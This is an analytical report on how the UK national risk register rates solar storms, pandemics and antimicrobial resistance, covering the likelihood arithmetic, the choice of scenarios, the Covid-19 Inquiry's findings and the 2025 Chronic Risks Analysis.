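| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% per decade | 1.5% | 0.3–4.6% | 1–5% |
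| Coefficient Giving, first estimate | 0.33% per decade | 0.17% | 0–2.0% | under 0.2% |

The boundary between likelihood scores of 3 and 4 is 5%, which corresponds to a return period of 98 years. A storm that occurs once in 100 years scores 3, while Riley's 12% per decade scores 4. No one could use the existing data to tell those two rates apart. The interval for Riley and Love's power law spans three bands, so the statistics alone can't determine the score.

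In 2025 the government chose the higher band, putting the chance of a severe space weather event within five years at 5–25%, according to the National Audit Office. The expert group's range of 3–12% per decade converts to 1.5–6.2% in five years, which is mostly in the band below. The Cabinet Office's public entry, *Severe space weather*, doesn't explain the choice. Officials may have been cautious because the estimate was so near the boundary, or they may have counted storms somewhat weaker than Carrington's. If they relied on the older storms, they also had a good argument, because three in 160 years implies a 9% chance in five years.

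A return period is also easy to misread as a timetable. The academy stresses that a storm with a return period of 79 years is not overdue after 150 years without one. Solar storms on this scale occur more or less at random, so the next one could come in two years or in 300.

### A scenario for each kind of infrastructure

The Dst index is useful for comparing storms, but it is a poor guide to the damage they do. In October 2003 a storm drove a current of up to 57 amps through a Finnish gas pipeline. A storm the following month had a stronger Dst but drove a current of only up to 24 amps. In August 1972 an exceptionally fast coronal mass ejection caused an intense radiation storm, yet the Dst reached only about −120 nT. This is why each of the expert group's scenarios has its own physical measures.

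For the power grid, the worst case is a change in the magnetic field of 5,000 nT per minute, in a single spike lasting one to five minutes. The spike would produce an electric field of more than 20 volts per kilometre in the ground. The fastest change on record in Britain is 1,100 nT per minute, at Eskdalemuir in Scotland in March 1989, and a station in southern Sweden measured about 2,700 in 1982. In this worst case, the group expects regional power cuts and damage to some transformers. Replacing a transformer takes a month or two if there is a spare in the country, and much longer if a new one has to be built.

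The figure of 5,000 comes from a statistical analysis of magnetic records from northern Europe. The analysis estimated that the fastest change in 100 years would be between 1,000 and 4,000 nT per minute at magnetic latitudes of 55–60° north. The expert group chose a value near the upper limit of the uncertainty. This is sensible for planning, but a change that fast may well be rarer than once in 100 years, so an official who rated the scenario's likelihood at 1 in 100 could be overstating it.

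For aviation, the main measure is the radiation dose to people flying at 40,000 feet on a high-latitude route, such as London to Los Angeles. The February 1956 event would have given them about 7 millisieverts (mSv). The group uses instrument records and proxies to put the worst event in 150 years at four times that strength, which gives 28 mSv. The estimated dose is 17 mSv for a once-in-100-years event and 150 mSv for a once-in-1,000-years event. Airlines keep their crews' exposure below 20 mSv a year, so one flight could exceed a crew member's annual limit. In a short event like the one in 1956, most of the dose arrives within the first hour, which leaves little time to change course.

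The group concentrates on events that occur about once a century, a common benchmark in government risk assessment, but includes rarer ones if they could be catastrophic. According to Hapgood and colleagues, the old threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year no longer applies to natural hazards, and no formal lower limit has replaced it.

The scenarios are meant to be treated as a group, because a severe solar storm would cause many of them within a few days. Hapgood and colleagues explain that magnetic storms affect power grids, railways, satellite navigation and radio, while radiation storms affect satellites, aircraft and electronics on the ground. A government that planned for each scenario separately could find itself relying on the same engineers and backup generators for several of them at once. No one can predict the order of the failures, and some could make others worse.

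The register's scenario combines several flares, coronal mass ejections and radiation storms of varying strength over one to two weeks. Two weeks is about how long an active region takes to cross the side of the Sun that faces Earth. The Met Office, which now assesses the risk for the government, includes at least one event on the scale of 1859. The expert group also lists possible public reactions, such as stockpiling and the spread of conspiracy theories, but has not yet agreed on how to measure them.

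### When extrapolation fails

Estimating likelihood in this way requires a record of smaller events, some knowledge of the mechanism that produces them, and a process that stays reasonably stable.

Without smaller events, there is nothing to fit a curve to. Gaps in the record can also cause problems. The 1956 radiation storm was about 15 times too weak to show up in a single tree-ring or ice record, so scientists have instrument readings for modest events and proxies for enormous ones, but little in between. The estimate for a once-in-1,000-years flight has to bridge that gap. The smaller events must also be of the same kind as the large ones, or the extrapolation will go wrong as Riley's first estimate for fast ejections did.

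Knowing the mechanism helps researchers recognise near misses. In July 2012 an ejection comparable to Carrington's left the far side of the Sun and missed Earth. A model suggests it could have caused a storm of −1,182 nT if it had hit under the worst conditions. The ejection of August 1972 did hit, but its magnetic field pointed north, which limited the energy that could enter Earth's field. With a southward field it might have produced about −1,400 nT. Neither would appear as an extreme event in a list of damage on Earth. Theoretical arguments also put the strongest possible storm at around −2,000 to −2,500 nT, whereas Love found that the modern data were insufficient to establish a useful limit.

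Solar storms come closest to meeting the requirement of a stable process, but they don't fully meet it. Riley and Love warn that their figures may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period. Past frequencies are a much weaker guide for a hazard that depends on human decisions or fast-changing technology, as AI loss of control does.

The damage a solar storm would cause can also change even if the Sun's behaviour doesn't. The National Audit Office reports early findings that some parts of the electricity system may be less vulnerable to the direct effects of space weather than experts had thought, while the system's vulnerability to failures in telecoms and data services is increasing. Assessors would therefore have to revise the impact score from time to time even if they knew exactly how often storms occur.

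## Choosing which version of the hazard to plan for: pandemics

Officials had to rate solar storms from a handful of events, none of which had badly damaged the country. For pandemics they had a record of real disasters, and influenza was on the public register from the start, but they went wrong in choosing which kind of pandemic to plan for. Before 2020 they had one entry for a huge outbreak of influenza and another for a small outbreak of a new disease, and neither matched Covid-19, which was a huge outbreak of a new disease.

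### The two disease entries in the first register

When the UK government published its first register in 2008, it based the entry for pandemic influenza mainly on three pandemics. The worst, in 1918–19, caused an estimated 228,000 additional deaths in the UK and 20–40 million worldwide. Those of 1957 and 1968 together caused 1–4 million deaths worldwide. Experts agreed that another pandemic was very likely but could not predict when. Officials expected that up to half the population might become infected and that 50,000 to 750,000 people would die. In 2010 the government still ranked pandemic disease as the highest risk on its chart.

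Two recent scares had also drawn attention to infectious disease. SARS, a severe respiratory illness caused by a new coronavirus, spread from Asia in 2002–03. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed people in Asia and infected poultry in Britain. The 2008 register puts H5N1 under animal disease because people rarely caught it without intense exposure to infected birds, but scientists feared such a strain would begin to pass easily between people. The register doesn't explain how much either scare influenced the rating. By 2008 the government had stockpiled enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu to treat a quarter of the population, agreed advance contracts for a pandemic vaccine and published a national framework for responding to influenza.

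SARS had more influence on the separate entry for new and emerging infectious diseases. In the previous 25 years, scientists had identified more than 30 such diseases, most of which can pass between animals and people. SARS reached more than two dozen countries, infected over 8,000 people and killed more than 750 before health workers contained it in July 2003. Officials thought a similar disease was unlikely to spread to the UK. If one did, and the country was slow to respond, they expected an outbreak like the one in Toronto, which had 251 cases over several months. For every confirmed patient there, health workers investigated 10 possible cases and followed up 100.

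The flu entry drew on pandemics that nobody had stopped, while the emerging disease entry drew on an outbreak that health workers had contained. The sample of new diseases was far too small to show that they don't spread around the world as flu does, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the two entries.

### High confidence about influenza

Swine flu, a new strain of influenza, caused a pandemic in 2009. It killed at least 18,500 people worldwide and was much milder than the scenario the government had planned for. Officials sensibly kept the high rating, since one mild pandemic doesn't rule out a severe one. But swine flu was also the fourth influenza pandemic in less than a century, so it made influenza seem even more like the obvious example to plan for.

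The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released two pages on disease from a classified National Risk Assessment written a few years before Covid-19. In it, the Cabinet Office (2024) had high confidence in its rating of pandemic influenza because much was known about the disease. The scenario included waves of 12–15 weeks, up to 750,000 deaths, and a fifth of workers absent at the peak. The Cabinet Office also warned that a pandemic could be significantly worse than this scenario.

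They had low confidence in the rating for emerging diseases because they knew much less about them. Judging from past outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and MERS (another coronavirus, first identified in 2012), they expected cases among returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and hospital staff. They thought such an outbreak was unlikely to threaten the wider country "through sustained spread".

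Some officials had considered the alternative. Another pre-pandemic assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), rates the wider threat from MERS as low but notes that a new airborne disease could spread from person to person in a sustained way. It gives this possibility as a reason to take infection control seriously, but doesn't use it as the scenario.

Low confidence fairly described the evidence, and it was a good reason to plan for a wider range of outcomes, including one in which containment failed. Instead, the entry that officials trusted least described the smallest outbreak, and their most trusted entry covered only influenza.

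### Covid-19 beside the 2017 figures

The 2017 register was the last public edition before Covid-19. The table compares the Cabinet Office figures for both entries with the approximate toll of the pandemic.

| | People affected in the UK | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza, 2017 entry | up to 50% of the population with symptoms | 20,000–750,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease, 2017 entry | several thousand with symptoms | up to 100 |
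| Covid-19 | tens of millions infected | more than 200,000 |

Covid-19 met the 2017 register's definition of an emerging infectious disease, but it killed more than 2,000 times as many people as the upper figure in the entry for such diseases. Its death toll was well within the range given for influenza, so an official who had asked only how many people a pandemic might kill would have found a reasonable answer in the influenza entry.

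The comparison is slightly unfair to the influenza scenario, which assumes that countermeasures don't work. Covid-19 would have killed more people without lockdowns and, later, vaccines, so the 750,000 figure doesn't look excessive as a worst case.

So the failure was mainly that nobody had written a scenario for an unfamiliar disease that spread everywhere, rather than a failure of scale. Officials had split these properties between two scenarios. In one, the disease spread everywhere, but doctors already had drugs for it and knew how to make a vaccine. In the other, the disease was unfamiliar and had no treatment, but health workers could stop it by tracing contacts.

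### The Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism

The Inquiry published its first report, *Module 1 report*, in July 2024. Its chair, Baroness Hallett (2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the country assessed risks and planned to manage them. In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad had believed it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

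Hallett mainly criticised planners for relying on a single influenza scenario and giving too little thought to other pathogens. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with only one type of pandemic. According to Hallett, officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it.

She also criticised the neglect of prevention. The UK had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly in a pandemic. The worst-case method may have encouraged this neglect. Assessors assume that countermeasures fail, which is reasonable for estimating how many people could die in the worst case. But if planners then treat the worst case as a forecast, they will concentrate on mortuaries and staff shortages and see little point in preparing to slow the spread.

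Another criticism concerned how risks interact. The classified influenza entry says that a pandemic would worsen most other emergencies because every sector would be short of staff, and it lists some linked risks, such as severe cold and the failure of telephone networks. However, it doesn't cover what months of restrictions would do to schools, businesses and people already in poor health. Hallett found that the pandemic strategy had taken too little account of the economic and social consequences of the response.

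Hallett also found that ministers saw too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't challenge it enough, that advisers were prone to groupthink, and that the UK had failed to learn enough from its own exercises and from earlier outbreaks. Another scenario in the register would therefore not have been enough by itself, because someone would also have had to turn it into a plan.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's Statement* asked for an approach that evaluates "a wider range of actual risks". The government replied in January 2025 that it had already reviewed and strengthened the national assessment and brought in more external challenge. In its July 2025 update, it added that it would review how to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. It also began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to test the country's capabilities against a broader set of scenarios.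 The 2026 register still uses a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

### Whether the influenza plans were reusable

A good argument for planning for influenza is that, as with other risks, officials were planning for consequences that many emergencies share. The classified influenza entry refers planners to shared assumptions about excess deaths, disruption to health services, transport and food supply, and British nationals needing help to return from abroad. Covid-19 caused most of these problems. A hospital's plan for a fifth of its staff to be absent would be useful whichever virus made them ill.

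On this view, influenza was also the best choice, because it had caused every confirmed respiratory pandemic of the previous hundred years and planners with limited money should start with the most likely case.

The argument works well for consequences but less well for countermeasures. Tamiflu acts on influenza viruses and is no use against a coronavirus. The vaccine contracts in the 2008 register depended on manufacturers adapting a familiar kind of vaccine within four to six months of a pandemic starting. The UK lacked the capabilities that would have helped against either kind of virus, such as mass testing and contact tracing.

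Planners can therefore check whether each item in a plan would still be useful if the hazard differed from the scenario in one important respect, for example if no drug worked, or if people became infectious before they felt ill. The 2008 register contains the material for such a check, because it describes a pandemic that infects half the population and, on the next page, a new disease that reached two dozen countries.

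### A general pandemic scenario

After Covid-19, officials rewrote both entries. The classified chapter on disease, available as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), replaces pandemic influenza with a general pandemic and doesn't specify how the disease spreads. In this scenario, half the population falls ill. Of those people, 4% (about 1.34 million) need hospital care and 2.5% (about 840,000) die. Officials also raised their estimates of the likelihood of both a pandemic and an emerging disease outbreak.

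The new emerging disease scenario has fewer cases than the 2017 entry but more deaths. Up to 10 infected people enter the country before border measures begin, and the outbreak grows to as many as 2,000 cases. A quarter of the patients die, or about 500 people, and health workers have to trace up to 200,000 contacts. The tracing succeeds because the virus doesn't spread easily and people show symptoms by the time they become infectious. People with Covid-19, by contrast, could pass it on before they felt ill.

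The assessors still describe a contained outbreak, but they now state what containment depends on. They add that if it fails, the outbreak becomes a large epidemic or a pandemic, and the pandemic entry applies. This closes much of the gap between the old entries, so a planner who reads about a new disease from abroad can no longer assume that it will stay small.

The pandemic scenario has changed less than its new name suggests. The old figure of 750,000 deaths assumes that half of 60 million people, roughly the UK population in the mid-2000s, fall ill and 2.5% of them die. Applying the same rates to 67 million people gives the new figure of 840,000. Officials seem to have kept the influenza rates and updated the population.

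The public entry, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, supports this reading. It describes the scenario as a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is close to a contradiction, and later describes it as based on "an influenza-like illness". According to the entry, the scenario uses a respiratory disease because the pandemics since 1900 make this the most likely cause of the next one. A new coronavirus, an enterovirus (usually mild, but can be serious if it infects the nervous system) and a sexually transmitted disease appear only as variations.

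The list of capabilities the country needs has changed more. The old public entries relied heavily on antivirals, vaccines and hygiene. The new entry calls for early detection, tests that laboratories can scale up, contact tracing, border measures and research to develop treatments for a new disease. Most of these would be useful against many pathogens.

### Planning by transmission route

The government now plans around five routes by which a disease can spread:

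- respiratory, through the air
- oral, through food and water
- blood or sexual contact
- touch
- vectors, which are living carriers such as mosquitoes

These categories are useful because the route largely determines which precautions work. Masks and ventilation, for example, help against an airborne virus but not against one carried by mosquitoes. Officials can plan measures for each route before they know which pathogen will spread that way. The UK government adds in its pandemic strategy that a disease may spread by several routes and that two pandemics may differ even if the same pathogen causes both.

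Preparation for the five routes is still uneven. The health department started with a plan for respiratory diseases and intended to adapt it to the other routes afterwards. This order is defensible if respiratory pandemics are the most likely, but the other plans are not ready yet.

### How a register can list an unknown pathogen

In the 2026 register, the main example of a pandemic is "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a possible future pandemic from a pathogen not yet identified. The UK government rates the pandemic risk as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely, assuming that up to 50% of the population would have symptoms. Its guide notes that this share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. The register still lists emerging disease separately, with Ebola and hantavirus as examples, and rates it one step lower for impact but in the same likelihood band.

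Officials can give a probability for Disease X, which no one can describe, because they are rating a class of events. Although Disease X itself has no record, there is a record of past pandemics, and a new pathogen caused each of them. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

The government doesn't publish its calculation, but a simple count gives a similar answer. Five well-known respiratory pandemics occurred between 1900 and 2025 (1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and Covid-19). That is a rate λ of 5 in 126 years, or about 0.04 a year. If pandemics occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−5λ), the formula used for solar storms. The table shows how the result depends on which pandemics are counted.

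| Pandemics counted, 1900–2025 | Number | Chance in five years | Register band |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 18% | 5–25% |
| Influenza only | 4 | 15% | 5–25% |
| The two deadliest in the UK (1918 and Covid-19) | 2 | 8% | 5–25% |
| 1918 only | 1 | 4% | 1–5% |

The band is fairly robust, since it changes only if the count falls to a single event, but the estimate fits pandemics in general better than the written scenario. The scenario's 840,000 deaths would be about 1.25% of the UK's population today, whereas the 1918 pandemic killed about 0.5%. No other pandemic since 1900 has killed as large a share as the scenario assumes either. If the 5–25% is meant to cover the full worst case, it is probably too high, unless assessors think that travel or changes in contact with animals have made severe pandemics more common.

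The same arithmetic shows that the historical record was a weak reason to ignore other viruses. Influenza caused every known respiratory pandemic from 1900 to 2018. But even if other viruses caused one every 40 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 119 years. The record was therefore compatible with up to a roughly 12% chance of such a pandemic in five years, which is within the band the government now uses for disease X.

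Hallett's table of past pandemics includes one from 1889 to 1894 that killed about 132,000 people in the UK. People called it Russian flu, but scientists aren't sure whether the cause was influenza or a coronavirus that now circulates as a common infection. So Britain may have had a coronavirus pandemic in the nineteenth century and recorded it as influenza.

### An agency that declined to rate disease X

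The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the government body that deals with outbreaks and other threats to public health, instead left disease X out of its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). The HSRA covers 22 health risks with much the same method as the national register, and UKHSA's analysts decided that this method wasn't appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". They expect that such a disease would resemble one of the scenarios they did write, but they don't guarantee it.

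The agency wrote separate scenarios for an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic, and rated them as the two greatest risks. Naming the disease lets analysts estimate how well existing drugs would work, how quickly manufacturers could make a vaccine and which groups would suffer most. For the influenza pandemic, they estimated a cost of £1.9 trillion and 270 million lost school days. A scenario for an unknown pathogen can't support all of that detail unless its writers implicitly give the pathogen the properties of a known one.

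The national register does this. The agency adapted its influenza scenario from the register's general pandemic and kept the figures for how many people would fall ill and need hospital care, so the two bodies disagree more about the name than about the disease. The name still matters, because "disease X" reminds planners that the next pathogen may not respond to the drugs in the stockpile, and two named scenarios could suggest that the list is complete.

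In 2019, the agency's approach would probably have served the country better than a single influenza scenario, because someone would have had to think through a coronavirus pandemic. It wouldn't have helped with a pathogen unlike either example. Listing the class deals with that problem only if officials also write variations that differ in ways that affect the response.

### The best-documented version

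Influenza represented pandemics in the register because it had the best record, which is an easy mistake to make when a method favours good evidence. The influenza entry had historical death tolls, models and expert agreement behind it, so it received a high confidence rating. An entry for a pandemic from an unfamiliar virus would have had a vague scenario and a low rating, and a department choosing where to spend money would have found it hard to defend. But a good record of one kind of pandemic shows only that people have studied it well, and is weak evidence that the next pandemic will be of that kind.

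Choosing a class also takes judgement. In 2017, assessors could have justified classing a new coronavirus as an emerging disease, for which the entry suggested up to 100 deaths, or as a respiratory virus that could cause a pandemic, for which the only entry suggested up to 750,000. When a hazard fits two classes with such different records, planners need a scenario for each until there is evidence to rule one out.

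A class can also be too broad to plan for. "Infectious disease" covers everything from a cold to the plague, so a department couldn't use it to decide what to stockpile or which training exercises to run. Grouping diseases by transmission route is a reasonable compromise, since there are only five routes and each implies different measures.

Planners could repeat their old mistake by focusing too narrowly on respiratory disease, as they once did on influenza. The Health Security Agency hasn't yet written a pandemic scenario for any other route of transmission, and its analysts acknowledge that this may skew their results towards respiratory risks. HIV, which spreads through blood and sex, has killed tens of millions of people worldwide, but a reader of their chart might reasonably infer that diseases spread in these ways cause only small outbreaks.

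## Deciding whether a hazard is an emergency or a long-term trend: antimicrobial resistance

A pandemic begins and ends, so officials can at least ask how likely one is in the next five years. Antimicrobial resistance is harder to classify because it builds over decades without anyone declaring an emergency. The UK government took two years to decide how its national register should treat resistance. Eight years later, it removed all such long-term risks from the register and promised a separate method for them.

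### The Chief Medical Officer's case

As Chief Medical Officer for England, Sally Davies was the government's senior medical adviser and wrote an annual report that is partly independent advocacy. In March 2013 she used *Annual Report of the Chief Medical Officer, Volume Two, 2011* to ask politicians to put antimicrobial resistance on the national risk register, specifically the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The Department of Health had already put it on its own risk register at her request, and the environment department's board had agreed in December 2012 to do the same.

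The UK Government press release *Antimicrobial resistance poses 'catastrophic threat', says Chief Medical Officer* quotes her warning that within 20 years people could die after minor surgery from infections that no antibiotic could treat. The proposal also had support outside medicine. Cole's *The Danger of Antibiotics Resistance* backed it the same day on behalf of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

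Davies argued that policy had focused too narrowly on MRSA, a resistant form of a common skin bacterium. Hospitals had cut reported MRSA bloodstream cases in England from 7,700 in 2003/4 to 1,185 in 2011, but by then Gram-negative bacteria, a large group with an outer membrane that keeps many drugs out, were a much bigger problem. Laboratories in England, Wales and Northern Ireland reported 99,000 bloodstream infections in 2011/12, and *E. coli*, a Gram-negative species, caused about 36% of them. European data suggested that 30% of patients died if the *E. coli* in their blood was resistant to several drugs, compared with 15% if it responded to treatment.

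Her report applied these death rates to about 50,000 Gram-negative bloodstream infections a year, of which some 15% were resistant. It estimated up to 5,000 deaths a year, half of them from resistant bacteria. The estimate for resistant bacteria roughly follows from the figures, since 50,000 × 0.15 × 0.30 is 2,250 deaths. But about 1,125 of the 7,500 patients with resistant infections would have died even if drugs could have killed their bacteria, so resistance itself accounts for roughly the other 1,125 deaths.

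The most alarming trend concerned carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors had kept in reserve for very sick patients. As bacteria became resistant to an older group of drugs, the cephalosporins, doctors used carbapenems more often. This favoured bacteria that make carbapenemases, enzymes that destroy carbapenems. Public Health England's *Carbapenemase-producing Enterobacteriaceae* (2016) lists 3 confirmed samples of gut bacteria with these enzymes in 2003, 571 in 2011 and 794 in 2012. (Davies's chart stopped at 2011.) The table counts samples, not patients, and laboratories may have sent in more of them as they became aware of the problem. But the bacteria were also spreading. Davies's report described two of the enzymes spreading among *Klebsiella*, a gut bacterium, in north-west England, while others arrived from the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East, in some cases with people wounded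 in conflicts.

Only five antibiotics in the later stages of human trials would help against multi-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, and none belonged to a new class. Companies had little reason to develop more, because patients take antibiotics for days instead of years and doctors hold the newest ones in reserve while their patents run down.

All this was good evidence of a worsening trend, though with exceptions. Cephalosporin resistance in British *E. coli* had levelled off or fallen slightly since 2008, possibly because hospitals were prescribing those drugs less. A register entry needs an event that might strike the country at a particular time, and the report did not contain one.

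### Two years to a partial listing

The government had not yet added resistance to the national register by March 2014, although some official notices from 2013 read as if it had. Davies told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that month that resistance was on the two departmental registers and that officials were still preparing the case for the national one (*Oral evidence*, 2014). The notices may have confused the two kinds of register.

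Andrew Miller, who was chairing the committee as he had during its volcanic ash inquiry, asked whether she still wanted resistance on the list. She did, and thought the problem had, if anything, got worse. Her colleagues were following Cabinet Office guidelines and had held "expert workshops on the modelling". She expected the Cabinet Office to confirm before the summer what form the update would take, and hoped resistance would be listed by Christmas.

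The entry for antimicrobial resistance appeared in March 2015. Severe space weather had entered the classified assessment more quickly, about a year after the first discussions, even though no Chief Medical Officer had campaigned for it in public. The modelling may explain part of the difference, because officials could base the space weather scenario on the storm of 1859 but had no past outbreak to use for resistance.

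Resistance also got less than Davies had asked for. Cole (2015), in *Antimicrobial resistance*, writes that after long consultations within government, it received a passage of text in the register but not its own place on the matrix, the chart of likelihood against impact. UK Parliament's *The challenge of antimicrobial resistance*, a Commons Library briefing, says resistance joined the register in 2015, which is true only of the text. Pharmafile's *Antibiotic resistance outbreak ‘could kill 80,000’, report warns* (2015) reported that the government had ranked it among its top civil emergencies, but resistance had no rank because it was not on the matrix.

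### The scenario of 80,000 deaths

The text did include a scenario for a widespread outbreak. About 200,000 people would catch a bacterial blood infection that existing drugs could not treat effectively, and 80,000 of them might die. According to BBC News' *Antibiotic resistance*, the Cabinet Office also expected many deaths from other resistant infections.

Cole attributes the figures, 200,000 infections and a death rate of 40%, to the reasonable worst-case method of the classified assessment. Experts presumably worked them out in the workshops that Davies mentioned, but they reached the public without the model behind them.

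The death rate is moderately higher than the 30% that Davies had quoted for multi-resistant *E. coli*, and it seems reasonable for an infection that no drug treats well. The number of infections is much further above earlier figures. It is about twice the number of bloodstream infections of every kind that laboratories in three of the UK's four nations had reported in a year, and about 27 times the 7,500 resistant Gram-negative infections implied by her report. For a single outbreak to infect that many people, the bacteria would have to spread far faster than they had so far, or the outbreak would have to last for years.

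Some readers took the figure of 80,000 deaths as a continuing toll. Scientist Live's *80,000 deaths could be avoided with new antibiotics*, for example, reported that this many people might die every year. This misreading is easy to make when a government describes a yearly problem as an outbreak.

The 2015 scenario's single outbreak is harder to defend than its death toll. In *Written evidence (NLR0015)*, sent to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026, the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy argues that resistance will not arrive "as a sudden surge" but will wear down the health service until it can no longer cope. Resistance kills 80,000 people in the UK in about ten and a half years without any outbreak, based on the later official estimate of 7,600 deaths a year. A planner who prepared only for the 2015 scenario would have bought isolation beds and missed most of the harm, such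 as longer hospital stays and operations that become too risky to perform.

### Ten million deaths a year

While officials were preparing the entry, an independent review produced a second set of figures. The Prime Minister had announced the review in July 2014, and the economist Jim O'Neill led it. According to UK Parliament's summary of its early findings, resistance was killing 700,000 people a year worldwide and, if left unchecked, could kill 10 million a year by 2050. World economic output would then be 2.0–3.5% lower than otherwise. The often-quoted cost of 100 trillion US dollars is the total up to 2050, or roughly 3 trillion a year.

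These figures came more than a year after Davies's call, so they were not part of her original case, but they were useful to people who wanted governments to treat resistance as a security threat. Cole compared the 10 million deaths with the about 18,000 people terrorists killed in 2013. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first number is a projection for 2050 and the second is a count from a past year. Even so, by the review's figure for current deaths, resistance was killing nearly 40 times as many people as terrorism.

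The figure of 10 million deaths is a projection of what might happen if nobody acted, but writers often repeat it as a forecast. The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University gives the example of Bill Bryson's popular book *The Body*, which relies on a radio programme and a chemistry news site. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* attributes a prediction of 10 million or more deaths to the United Nations.

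Researchers have since made much better estimates of the present toll. *Expert comment*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), describes the first comprehensive global analysis, which found that resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and that resistant infections played a role in 4.95 million. The lower figure counts only people who would have lived if their infections had responded to drugs, while the higher one also includes those who would have died anyway. The two figures in the calculation from Davies's report, 1,125 and 2,250 deaths, differ in the same way. UKHSA's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2024) attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 directly to resistance.

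Newer projections are also lower than O'Neill's. The Microbiology Society cites 39 million deaths by 2050, an average of about 1.5 million a year from 2025, though the yearly toll would be higher by the end. The University of Oxford's 2022 claim that the world was already far closer to 10 million deaths a year than expected is true only of the 4.95 million figure, which includes deaths that better drugs would not have prevented.

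Estimates of the economic cost vary even more. The medical charity Wellcome gives a loss of 1–3.4 trillion dollars a year by 2030, while the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy cites a model in which the world economy is 1.7 trillion dollars smaller by 2050. None of these figures would have helped an official score the UK's risk over the next few years, because they are global and mostly concern later decades.

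### Why a slow process does not fit the matrix

Every risk on the matrix needs a likelihood, and antimicrobial resistance is already happening, so its likelihood is 100%. If assessors scored the whole process, its death toll would easily count as catastrophic, but so would the toll from smoking. If they scored every steady cause of death this way, many would land in the same corner, and the matrix would no longer help anyone set priorities among emergencies.

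An assessor could instead pick a threshold, such as 20,000 deaths in a year, and estimate the chance of crossing it. But crossing it would not trigger any distinct event, and no emergency service would respond. Picking an outbreak, as the Cabinet Office did in 2015, gives responders something to plan for but leaves out most of the deaths.

A short assessment window can also hide a growing hazard. Between 2003 and 2012 the number of confirmed carbapenemase samples grew by an average of 86% a year. This did not look like a national emergency in any single year, and an official who looked only a few years ahead could have found the problem small every time. Davies told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a new drug takes at least 10 years to come into use, and usually 20. A government that waits until a disaster is likely within five years has therefore waited too long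 to have new drugs, its most important countermeasure, ready in time.

Resistance also causes much of its harm by making other emergencies worse. In a pandemic, for example, patients weakened by a virus may die of a bacterial infection that antibiotics would once have cured. Assessors would have to decide whether to count those deaths under the pandemic, resistance or both.

The difficulty lay in the scoring method, not in the legal definition. Cole points out that the register defined a civil emergency as "an event or situation" that threatens serious damage to human welfare, and resistance fits that definition.

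### The chronic category

In 2023 the government solved this by limiting the register to acute risks. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* gives two reasons: people who prepare for emergencies would find a list of discrete events easier to use, and chronic risks needed a separate process for identifying and managing them. The change followed a two-year review of the classified assessment, the most substantial since the assessment began. The Royal Academy of Engineering provided outside scrutiny, and officials also drew on a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning.

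Officials promised the new process in 2023 but did not publish the first Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) until July 2025. For about two years, the government regarded resistance as too slow for the register but had published no assessment under the new process.

The Cabinet Office developed the CRA with the Government Office for Science, whose staff specialise in structured thinking about the future. The CRA says that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Officials consulted experts inside and outside government to choose the 26 risks, including the impact of artificial intelligence. For each risk, they reviewed the literature and asked academics and other departments to challenge their reading of it. They then described possible futures, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where there were none.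 Finally, they mapped how chronic and acute risks affect one another.

| | Acute risk in the register | Chronic risk in the CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is this event, and how bad would it be? | How is this problem developing, and what does it make worse? |
| Period | two or five years | the present, the short term and the longer term |
| Likelihood | one of five bands | none |
| Impact | a score from 1 to 5 | a description in words |
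| Scenario | a reasonable worst case | several possible futures |
| Revision | risk by risk, as evidence changes | a new analysis before the end of the Parliament |

The four-page entry on resistance reports that people's use of antibiotics rose by 46% worldwide between 2000 and 2018, and that severe resistant infections in England rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000. It still quotes the estimate of 100 trillion dollars. In one of its possible futures, other countries curb their use of antimicrobials as the UK has. In another, microbes resistant to many drugs become dominant in health care, and hip replacements and caesareans become more dangerous. The entry doesn't indicate which is more likely.

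The CRA also includes instructions for a workshop in which participants choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short stories about how these might combine to affect their organisation. They follow the consequences for up to 20 years, then decide what to change, continue and close down. A hospital could reasonably use this to find weaknesses in its long-term plans, but not to work out how many beds or doses it would need.

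### Whether the move was a gain or a loss

The chronic category suits most of what governments can do about resistance. Prescribing fewer antibiotics, improving hygiene, tracking resistant strains and paying for drug development are continuous policies, and an emergency plan would add little to them. These policies didn't depend on the register either. The government published a five-year strategy in 2013, before the 2015 entry, and its latest action plan runs to 2029. Resistance had no score in the 2015 entry, so compared with that entry, it did not lose one by leaving the register.

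Antimicrobial resistance no longer has a national planning scenario. The lead department for an acute risk must describe a worst case, and local responders can ask whether they could cope with it. The CRA's entry on resistance describes no worst case and names no lead department. The mitigations it lists are examples that "may not represent current government policy".

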